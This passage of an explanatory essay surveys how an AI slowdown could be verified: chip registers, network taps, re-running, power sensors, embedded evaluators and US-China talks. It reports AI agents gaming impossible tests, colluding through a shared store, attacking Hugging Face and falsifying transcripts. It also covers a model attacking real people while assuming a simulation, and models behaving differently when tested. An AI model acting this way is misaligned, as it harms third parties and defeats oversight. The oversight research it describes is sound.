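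The best reply is to compare tests with real use, as researchers did when they caught Volkswagen by measuring its cars on the road. At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen made this comparison for six models in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). All six behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real work, whereas Volkswagen's cars polluted less in tests than on the road. Telling a model what the test measured changed the results significantly, but telling it only that it was in a test did not. A wrong description of what the test measured moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one.

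These findings fit peralice's better than they first appear to. The added sentence told Fable 5.2 that it was in a test, but also hinted that the test was about behaviour. A model may do better in a test than in real use if it infers the test's purpose correctly, and worse if it infers the wrong one.

A model can also mistake real life for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model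 suspected a simulation. This is sensible advice for failed tests, but it does not make a passed test more convincing.

The claim therefore rests mostly on the second obstacle, because a model that is safe and one that only behaves well in tests can produce the same results. Outside inspectors could check records of real use, but these belong to the company and contain its customers' private conversations, so the company may refuse access. Even with access, inspectors could not rule out rare failures. If they read *n* randomly chosen records and find no violation, they can be 95% confident only that the true violation rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean records, a model could still misbehave up to about 300 times in every million uses, and a government would have to decide whether to accept that.

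## 2023 to 2026: Methods for checking how AI chips are used

A training run puts nothing in the air for outsiders to sample, but a very large one needs tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as a town. A cloud company, which rents out chips, can work out how much compute a customer has used from a formula in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026):

compute = peak speed × utilisation × time × number of chips

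Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and at 40% utilisation an H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A developer who wanted to complete 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, would need

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

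*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts. At that rate, 32,000 would draw about 32 megawatts, roughly as much as 27,000 American homes, and cooling could add several megawatts more.

Newer hardware reduces these numbers. Each processor in Nvidia's GB200 systems is about two and a half times as fast as an H100 and uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. At the same utilisation, about 13,000 of them could finish the run on 26 megawatts. If the developer also switched to lower-precision arithmetic, which roughly doubles the speed, about 6,400 processors and 13 megawatts would be enough. That would still require a large building, but Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites may start to miss data centres below about 10 megawatts.

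### From one proposal to six layers

In March 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist at Harvard, proposed using these physical needs to check limits on training. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights it was working on. The owner would keep the code, the data and a series of partly trained copies of every model. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the owner to match each one to a declared training run. They could then repeat a short stretch of that run, from one saved copy to the next, and check whether the resulting weights matched the saved ones. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly collect enough for an undeclared run.

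Later designs keep this outline but depend less on the chips, because an owner may have tampered with them. Scher and Thiergart (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024), Harack and colleagues, and Baker, Kulp and colleagues (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025) all propose adding equipment around the chips. In Baker and colleagues' account, inspectors have to confirm that declared work is what the owner says it is and that it follows the rules. They also have to confirm that there is no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres.

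Baker and colleagues describe six layers of monitoring that could show how AI chips are used: security features inside the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that any one layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself. Several imperfect layers would catch more violations together than one would alone, but some of their failures would be related, since taps and power meters both depend on the physical security of the same building.

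### Counting the chips

A chip register lists every advanced chip and where it is. Scher and Thiergart say governments could start one immediately by sending inspectors to data centres to count the chips and install cameras that would show if anyone took chips away.

Servers at known places could also establish roughly where a chip is, without a visit, by timing its replies to their messages. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the chip must be within 600 kilometres, because the signal had to travel both ways. An owner might prefer this to a visit because it does not reveal the exact site. But the chip has to sign its replies with a secret digital key, and a thief who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart think today's chips probably need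 better protection before this method is used.

New chips are easier to register than old ones because so few companies can make them. Besides TSMC and ASML, the industry depends on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for the fast memory that AI chips use. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could now follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, and halt production at any factory they couldn't monitor. They consider only whether this is technically possible, not whether governments or companies would agree to it.

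### Accounting for their hours

Even a perfect register doesn't show what the chips are doing. *Compute accounting* tries to establish this by adding up chip-hours. The run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million hours of H100 time. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days, so if inspectors can confirm how more than 68% of them were used, too few remain for the whole run. The owner could still spread a hidden run over several quarters, which would take longer but leave fewer unexplained chip-hours in each.

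*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes accounts of chip use that start with the company's own logs. These would record the chip-hours, chip type, time and user for each job, plus the code and data for research jobs. People and AI systems would sort the jobs by purpose. About every two weeks, the company would publish the totals, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it says do not make its models more capable, and an outside auditor would check them.

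Dean and Larsen want to limit the share of compute that a company spends on making its models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to customers. They concede that it is hard to define which work counts towards the limit, and that a company with strong reasons to cheat could defeat their basic method. They think extra measures could cut the error to about 6%. That might be accurate enough for a rule about how a company divides its compute, but not for a ban on any run of 10²⁶ operations, because 6% of a million chips is 60,000, almost twice as many as such a run needs.

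Renting makes chip use harder to track because a customer can split one job among several cloud companies so that none of them sees anything unusual. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore suggests that the companies share information, much as banks do to catch money laundering.

### Recording a data centre's traffic

An owner could rewrite its logs before showing them to anyone. A *network tap*, a device on the cables that carry data in and out of a cluster of chips, would make this much harder. Giving inspectors a copy of all the traffic would expose customers' conversations, so the device would give them only a *hash* of each batch of data. A hash is a short string of digits that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the data. The owner keeps the data. If inspectors later ask for the data behind a hash, the owner cannot substitute other data,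 because its hash would be different.

Both sides would have reason to distrust the device, as with the information barriers meant for checking warheads. The owner might suspect it of leaking secrets to the inspectors, and the inspectors might suspect it of letting some traffic through unrecorded. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) describes a design intended to remove the need for any processor that both sides trust.

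Their main tool is an optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that divides a beam of light. A splitter on the cable that carries the hashes lets the owner see exactly what the inspectors receive. Other splitters let each side watch what the other's equipment does, so neither has to trust the other's electronics.

The device also has to stop the owner from sending hidden messages out. Network traffic contains technical fields that can hold almost any number, so the owner could hide a message in them. The device overwrites these fields with random numbers that both sides help generate. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two, so the result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random. The timing of traffic could also carry a message, so the device holds the traffic briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule.

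Hashing may not keep a very short message secret, because an inspector could hash every likely sequence of tokens and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could try 5.2 × 10²⁰ guesses in a month. If about 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow any given one, a six-token message has only 10¹⁸ likely versions, which the chip could try in under two hours. Trying all 10³⁰ likely versions of a ten-token message would take about 160 million years. They therefore recommend hashing at least ten tokens at a time.

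Storage would be affordable. In their worst case, 100,000 chips produce 200 million tokens a second, and inefficient formatting uses 200 bytes per token. The owner would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. They estimate that this is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

Nobody had built the device when the paper appeared. Cankaya and colleagues ran a Python simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100,000. They point out that stock exchanges and military networks already use hardware that does parts of the job at full speed. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the salaries.

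They also identify a serious remaining weakness. Small variations in a model's answers are normal, and a dishonest owner could use them to carry hidden information. Existing checks would reduce this to roughly 0.1 bits per token, but 200,000 busy chips at 2,000 tokens a second each would still leak

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

At that rate, someone could send out a one-terabyte model in under three days, assuming the data centre is running at full capacity and the owner controls every answer. Even a much smaller leak would matter, because a forbidden model only has to get out once.

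A tap on the outside cables also cannot detect forbidden work whose results stay in the building. Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe taps on the cables between chips, which would record the training itself.

### Re-running a random sample

Hashes show that the owner has not changed the record, but not that the record was true to begin with. To check this, inspectors can pick segments of declared work at random and run them again. Suppose that 1% of the segments are false. Each check then has a 99% chance of landing on a true one, so the chance that 300 checks find at least one false segment is

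1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false segments, not on the size of the data centre. Inspectors would need about 3,200 checks to detect a share of 0.1% with similar confidence.

A full run of 10²⁶ operations would be easier to find than this, because 1% of 90 days' work in a data centre with 100,000 H100s is only about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. To hide the full run behind false entries, an owner would have to falsify about a third of the record, and ten checks would have a 98% chance of finding at least one false entry.

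These figures assume that all segments are the same size, that the owner commits to the record before learning which segments the inspectors will choose, and that a false segment always fails the test. If a false segment failed only half the time, 300 checks would detect false segments that made up 1% of the record 78% of the time, not 95%. The figures also assume that the record is complete, because inspectors cannot sample work that is missing from it.

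The test is harder because results can differ slightly between runs even when nobody is cheating. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and chips do not always add in the same order. Inspectors have to allow for these differences, which a cheat could exploit. Cankaya and colleagues report that engineers can now get identical results when running a model if the hardware, the software and the grouping of requests stay the same. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that does this for a large commercial model, apparently with little loss of speed.

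Re-running the work need not take much computing power. If the owner divided 90 days' work into 100,000 equal segments, checking 300 of them would repeat 0.3% of the work, which 300 chips could do in another 90 days. Finding a place for those chips is harder. The owner's code, and perhaps its model weights, would have to go into a data centre that a rival government also helps to guard, and only the result of the comparison could leave. Scher and Thiergart call infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order", and no two rival governments have built such a data centre.

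Successful re-runs would show that the owner described its work truthfully. Inspectors would still have to judge whether the rules allowed that work.

### Measuring electricity

A power meter outside the chips could help find work missing from the record, since every operation uses energy. But the amount of energy per operation depends on the number format, the data, and the chip's speed and voltage, all of which the owner controls.

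Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computation a perfect meter would fail to rule out. Leaving aside fans and other overheads, the largest share of a data centre's capacity that could go unnoticed is

declared share × (highest honest energy cost − lowest honest energy cost) ÷ lowest hidden energy cost

where the costs are per operation. Suppose that declared work takes up half the capacity and could honestly cost anything from 1.0 to 1.4 units of energy per operation, and that hidden work could cost as little as 0.8. Then the owner could hide computation worth 25% of capacity by doing the declared work cheaply and spending the energy it saved.

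Their measurements on Nvidia A100 chips were more discouraging than this example. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. A schedule designed to keep total energy unchanged hid at least 41%. When inspectors could also re-run the declared work under known conditions and impose other restrictions, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%. A meter therefore adds little by itself but could be useful alongside re-running.

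### Letting chips run models but not train them

Some proposals would forbid training but let data centres keep running approved models for customers. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, notes growing interest in such rules and says that checking training is arguably harder. Lui warns against putting most of the effort into the easier problem, because only checks on training would allow some training to continue.

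One way to enforce a ban on all training is to limit data transfer between chips, which exchange far more data when they train a model together than when they answer questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second and a token takes four bytes, a group needs to send only about one megabyte of text a second. At that speed, sharing one update for a model with 100 billion weights, or about 200 gigabytes, would take more than two days. Training methods that exchange updates rarely would weaken this limit but not remove it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could set it up with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code.

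The pattern of a chip's electricity use may also reveal training, even though the total reveals little about the amount of computation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test in which a coil recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a chip. Software used the current from when the chip was idle or running a model as a baseline, then flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. When the chip switched between permitted work and training, the software detected all 188 episodes of training, usually within about three seconds.

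This is a strong result for one small experiment, but two problems could limit its use in a real data centre. The software raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If 100,000 chips each had a sensor and the same rate held, inspectors would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would probably have to ignore single alarms and look for many chips behaving oddly at once. The software also has to learn from examples of permitted work. Kimpson found that if the owner secretly ran training during the recording of these examples, the software could later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording.

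Cryptography offers a way to check which model is running. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system in which a company commits to a model and then attaches to each answer a mathematical proof that this model produced it. The system uses zero-knowledge proofs, the idea that physicists borrowed for comparing warheads. Anthropic suggests that it could become one of several tools for checking compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. The proofs cover only the answers they come with, so inspectors would need another way to find out what other chips were doing.

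### Chips nobody declared

All these methods apply only to data centres that inspectors know about. Epoch AI has tried to find the world's largest ones from satellite pictures, building permits and company documents. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It looked only for large and conspicuous sites, so a government with spies and access to electricity records should be able to find more.

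Sales records reveal more than satellites do, but they identify the chips' owner and not necessarily the building that houses them. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. The 32,000 chips in the example are less than 1% of those 3.36 million.

In satellite images, a data centre is recognisable mainly by its cooling equipment, and a small one can look like an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for finding data centres above 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt site running 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to complete 10²⁶ operations. GB200 processors using less precise numbers could do it in about 116 days on the same power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls,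 searching for hidden chips will become unworkable before monitoring known ones does.

For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings. Tracking works best if it starts early, because someone may later have to find any chip sold before the register opens. Whistleblowers could help find those chips. Baker and colleagues say that programmes to protect and reward whistleblowers are relatively simple and ready to use, but that their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

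### Prototypes

By the summer of 2026 engineers had begun to build some of this equipment. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on the work in August. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering company Amodo, describes a pilot the company was building that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot uses DiFR, a method that checks a model's answers while allowing for the small differences between honest runs. Amodo was also working on power analysis and on ways to prove that a chip's memory has been wiped.

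In the second project, the start-up Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. This should give better evidence than a demonstration by the builders, although a test on a few racks cannot show how well the methods would work against a government trying to cheat in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

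| Method | State in late 2026 | What inspectors could learn | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Could start now | Size and layout of data centres | What the chips are doing |
| Company logs and audits | Detailed proposal | Code and projects, if auditors see full logs | Whether unlogged work took place |
| Network taps | Pilot under construction | Hashes, if the device works | Work whose results stay inside |
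| Re-running samples | Pilot under construction | Code and weights, if the trusted data centre leaks | Work missing from the record |
| Power and current sensors | Laboratory experiments | When chips are busy, and perhaps with what | The exact amount of computation |
| Satellites and sales records | In use | Locations and owners | Small sites and resold chips |

Security features inside the chips could eventually give the most precise evidence, but they are less developed than other methods. Some Nvidia chips can already run code in a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot look into. In principle, a developer could use this to prove facts about a training run without revealing the model. This still needs research before governments could rely on it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Governments would also have to trust the chip's maker, and Cankaya and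 colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single method can rule out sabotage by a capable state during design or manufacture.

A compromise is to put a separate secure processor next to each existing chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to chips already in use. They expected the vast majority of the methods they studied to need years of research.

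These estimates assume money and people that the field has mostly lacked. Cankaya's *all hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports on a meeting of about 40 specialists in Berkeley. They mostly agreed on a first system, in which owners declare their work and inspectors check it with add-on devices and a secure cluster. But they described the field as tiny and short of talent and funding, and they knew of almost nobody in China working on verification for a treaty. A workshop in May 2026 drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). IFP, an American think tank, wants the US government and industry to set up shared test sites and build one fully verifiable data centre.

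Until such equipment works, inspectors can use the cruder method of confirming that the chips are switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a reliable last resort because an operator can cut the power to a whole data centre from one place. Switching the chips off exposes no code or weights, but it also stops all permitted work. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, expects that a treaty signed today to pause training would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better tools would let them reopen.

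## 2026: The dispute over whether an AI slowdown could be verified

No government has yet signed an agreement that would need chip registers or network taps. But the question of a slowdown became urgent in the summer of 2026, because a group of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack.

OpenAI was testing the agents on a set of hacking exercises and meant to keep them apart. By mistake, some of the exercises were impossible to solve. From 8 July, agents looking for a way to cheat found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 joined in, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how the exercises were scored.

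### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, describes what OpenAI let outside investigators see. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The first visit was to last two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they asked about gaps in the data. They received more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. METR took no fee but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

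OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine and excluded its internal investigation, its plans to prevent a repeat, and a later break-in to its own systems by agents. It could remove any non-public information from the published account. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty to be published. METR says that the remaining cuts hid nothing important to its conclusions, except for those the text mentions. It also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

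To read all 1,300 extremely long transcripts in six days, the three investigators would each have had to finish about 72 a day, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Agents had also worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and about 7% of the transcripts METR checked contained small falsifications of this kind.

METR wants future investigators to have more access. They would need to run the models themselves, recreate the incident, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* went further, asking that investigators get the same access and editorial independence as the US agency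 that investigates plane crashes, and that the law require this if companies refused.

The investigation shows that outsiders can learn a great deal about an AI company's failures in a few days if the company cooperates. But the investigators arrived more than two weeks after the attack and published their findings six weeks after it, which is fast for an accident report but too late to serve as a warning.

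### Amodei's three steps

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two reasons to slow down: the attack, and AI's increasing role in building the next generation of AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. METR's investigation did not test this forecast. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported other researchers' view that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents.

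Amodei had seen little point in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Under his proposal, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

His plan has three steps:

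1. Every leading AI company admits *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei calls the first step the key to verifying any promise to slow down. A company might promise, for example, not to start a new training run until it has fixed a fault in its last model. Outsiders cannot see the fault or the run, but someone with access to the company's internal messages and computer logs has a good chance of noticing if the company breaks its promise. Amodei compares this to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

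The arrangement resembles one remedy Coe and Vaynman suggest for the danger of exposing secrets, in which a trusted third party inspects everything and reports only the result. It addresses both a company's refusal of access and its fear of losing secrets, but the public then has to trust the evaluator.

### What the evaluators could publish

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Six METR employees had desks and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

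Other companies have gone less far than Anthropic, though outside scrutiny of AI companies began before its announcement. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR also lists Amazon as a partner in its trial assessments. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement with the US government, pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but not necessarily to let them work inside the company.

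The first results from inside Anthropic came on 5 November. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators said they could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether the conclusions depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

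METR was still able to disagree with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The same day, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

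That speed did not break Anthropic's promise, which was to admit evaluators, not to slow down alone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that evaluators track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic expects its figures to change if companies agree on a slower pace. Until companies agree, the evaluators are mostly monitoring, because there is no agreed limit against which to verify compliance.

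Critics doubt that outside evaluators such as METR could verify a slowdown. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no power that the company cannot take away. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building used by some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable personal ties would have to step aside from an audit. Anthropic's own test of independence is mainly financial, and under it evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it for money or operations.

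The evidence since then supports both sides. METR published a disagreement that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid, so the evaluators provide some real oversight. But unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisors, Anthropic can end METR's access and decides what the public may read.

Amodei seems to accept that voluntary access is not enough. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over the work of improving itself, and govern the pace of development more broadly. Amodei still rejected a full pause as unworkable and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

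### Washington and Beijing

Beijing described Amodei's plan as a Cold War tactic, and US officials refused a moratorium, which he had not asked for. The Chinese objection is understandable. Amodei wants to work with China on safety while keeping American controls on chip exports, and he counts preserving the American lead among the benefits of a slowdown. The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan in 1946 for a similar reason: it would have had to accept controls while the United States still had the only bombs.

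The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit. The United States issued no matching statement at first, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* treats as telling.

Americans who favoured the talks disagreed about how much to attempt. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP wanted the government to use the dialogue to draft joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, hoped the talks could allow more time for research on controlling AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) made the more modest suggestion that each country improve its own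 safety work and share selected information about new threats and testing methods. Unofficial meetings between experts could handle the less sensitive subjects. This plan would need no inspectors, because each country would decide what to tell the other.

The governments have so far stayed close to the modest version. Economic officials meeting in New York before the next summit discussed early warnings of AI dangers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, but the leaders finished without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The two governments instead issued separate statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both governments announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with another round in or by November,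 and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They used different names for the subject, since Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks with China would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep people in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The two sides also planned to exchange testing methods, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported. A week later, before the November round, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

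An incident channel could help a government find out quickly whether an attack coming from the other country's computers was deliberate. Speed would matter, since the attack on Hugging Face lasted only a day or two. But the channel does not limit anything, and it gives neither side a way to check what the other reports. The 1986 Stockholm rules also began with announcements, in that case of military exercises, but they included a right to inspect.

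On 24 November, twelve American, Chinese and other specialists presented oversight, proof and infrastructure as complementary approaches to verification in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends that governments begin by turning broad aims into specific claims that somebody could check. For instance, "We develop AI responsibly" is too vague, but an outsider could confirm the claim "we tested this model for help with biological weapons before releasing it".

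Verification could rely on oversight, such as embedded evaluators; on proof, such as cryptography showing that a particular model produced a particular answer; or on infrastructure, such as monitoring equipment in data centres. Each depends on a different kind of trust. An American evaluator might satisfy the American public but not Beijing. A mathematical proof is equally valid in both countries, but it covers only the work the model's owner submits. Shih and colleagues therefore want research that both countries can trust, and they caution that the methods are at different stages of development and still need testing.

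None of this shows whether the United States or China would let the other's inspectors in. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track almost every new chip, but they say that concerns about sovereignty, law and commerce may stop an agreement before technical limits do. They did not study how the two countries would check each other's enforcement or respond to a violation.

### A lead that might last

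The hardest objection to an agreement is that a country far enough ahead in AI might stay ahead for good. Daley accepts that the leader would then have no reason to join even a system of mutual warning. The country behind would welcome the warning, but the leader would give up part of its advantage.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring must be better when cheating is more tempting, and a permanent lead would be extremely tempting. If a government stood to gain 99 times as much from a secret project as it would lose by being caught in time, monitors would need a 99% chance of catching it. They would also have to catch it before the AI model was finished, because the other side could not respond afterward.

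Monitors would therefore have to check often. If each check had a 30% chance of exposing a 90-day training run, a single quarterly visit would usually miss it, while six independent checks two weeks apart would have an 88% chance of exposing it before it ended.

However, leaders can be wrong about how long a lead will last. In 1947 Oppenheimer and Groves expected the Soviet Union to need another decade to build a bomb, but it had one two years later. The objection also depends on the leader being able to control what it builds. OpenAI could not keep its agents from talking to one another, and a government that fears losing control of its AI has a reason to slow down even when it is ahead. Still, a government's belief that its lead will last is enough for it to refuse an agreement, even if the belief is wrong, and better monitoring would not change its mind.

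### Lessons from arms control

Baker's 2023 study of nuclear verification is one of the more hopeful assessments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes its conclusion that, with certain preparations, the difficulties of verifying AI agreements could be "reduced to levels that were successfully managed in nuclear arms control". The history of nuclear inspection gives this some support. Inspectors learned to count warheads without seeing them and to find traces of uranium on a cleaned bench, and some of the methods now being developed for chips are no stranger than those were.

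The possibility of a lasting lead weakens the comparison, though. The strong nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones, and the IAEA could learn from its failure in Iraq because Iraq had not finished a bomb. If one undetected training run could give a country a permanent advantage, the first verification system for AI would have to work well. The nuclear powers also signed several of their agreements when each could already destroy the other, so neither gave up a chance to win outright. Baker's conclusion is therefore more convincing for countries that expect to stay roughly level than for one that expects to win.

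Daley himself argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any very large training run in advance, and a jointly run office would check their reports against other evidence. Both countries could keep developing AI without being taken by surprise.

Even if each report reveals little, a long series of them might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and how quickly the country could mobilise them. Each government would also worry about what a future AI system could work out from data the other side had stored. These concerns would lead each government to supply less data. Monitors would then be less certain that it was complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks would need more access,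 which would revive the original fear of spying.

The history of missile treaties shows that Daley's cycle is not inevitable. Better satellites made agreements easier, partly because they had already exposed much of what inspectors might see. But a satellite can photograph a silo without its owner's consent, while much of the evidence about a training run would have to come from the country under inspection, which can withhold it. The cycle therefore seems a more serious danger for AI than it was for missiles.

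Daley proposes ways to slow the cycle, but not to break it. One is to design monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from all other information and let the inspected country check what the monitors collected and kept. The covers over warheads under New START did something similar, but nobody has shown that this approach would work for a large data centre against a hostile state. Daley also wants independent teams to test proposed ways of cheating and publish how likely each is to succeed, so that opponents cannot treat every imaginable trick as proof that verification is hopeless. During the nuclear test ban talks, people on both sides chose the assumptions about muffled explosions that suited them.

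Both countries could begin this work before agreeing to any limit. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the monitoring system for the comprehensive test ban, and in 1988 the superpowers measured each other's explosions while an earlier treaty was still unratified. AI researchers do not have two decades, because the compute needed for a given ability is falling, and a method that could detect a dangerous training run when testing began might no longer work when it ended. Daley therefore recommends short rounds of testing that the two countries could start separately or unofficially.

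Joint tests would not persuade a government that was sure of winning, but it would give up little by taking part, because it could do so without accepting a limit. If its lead later turned out to be temporary, the verification methods would be more developed.
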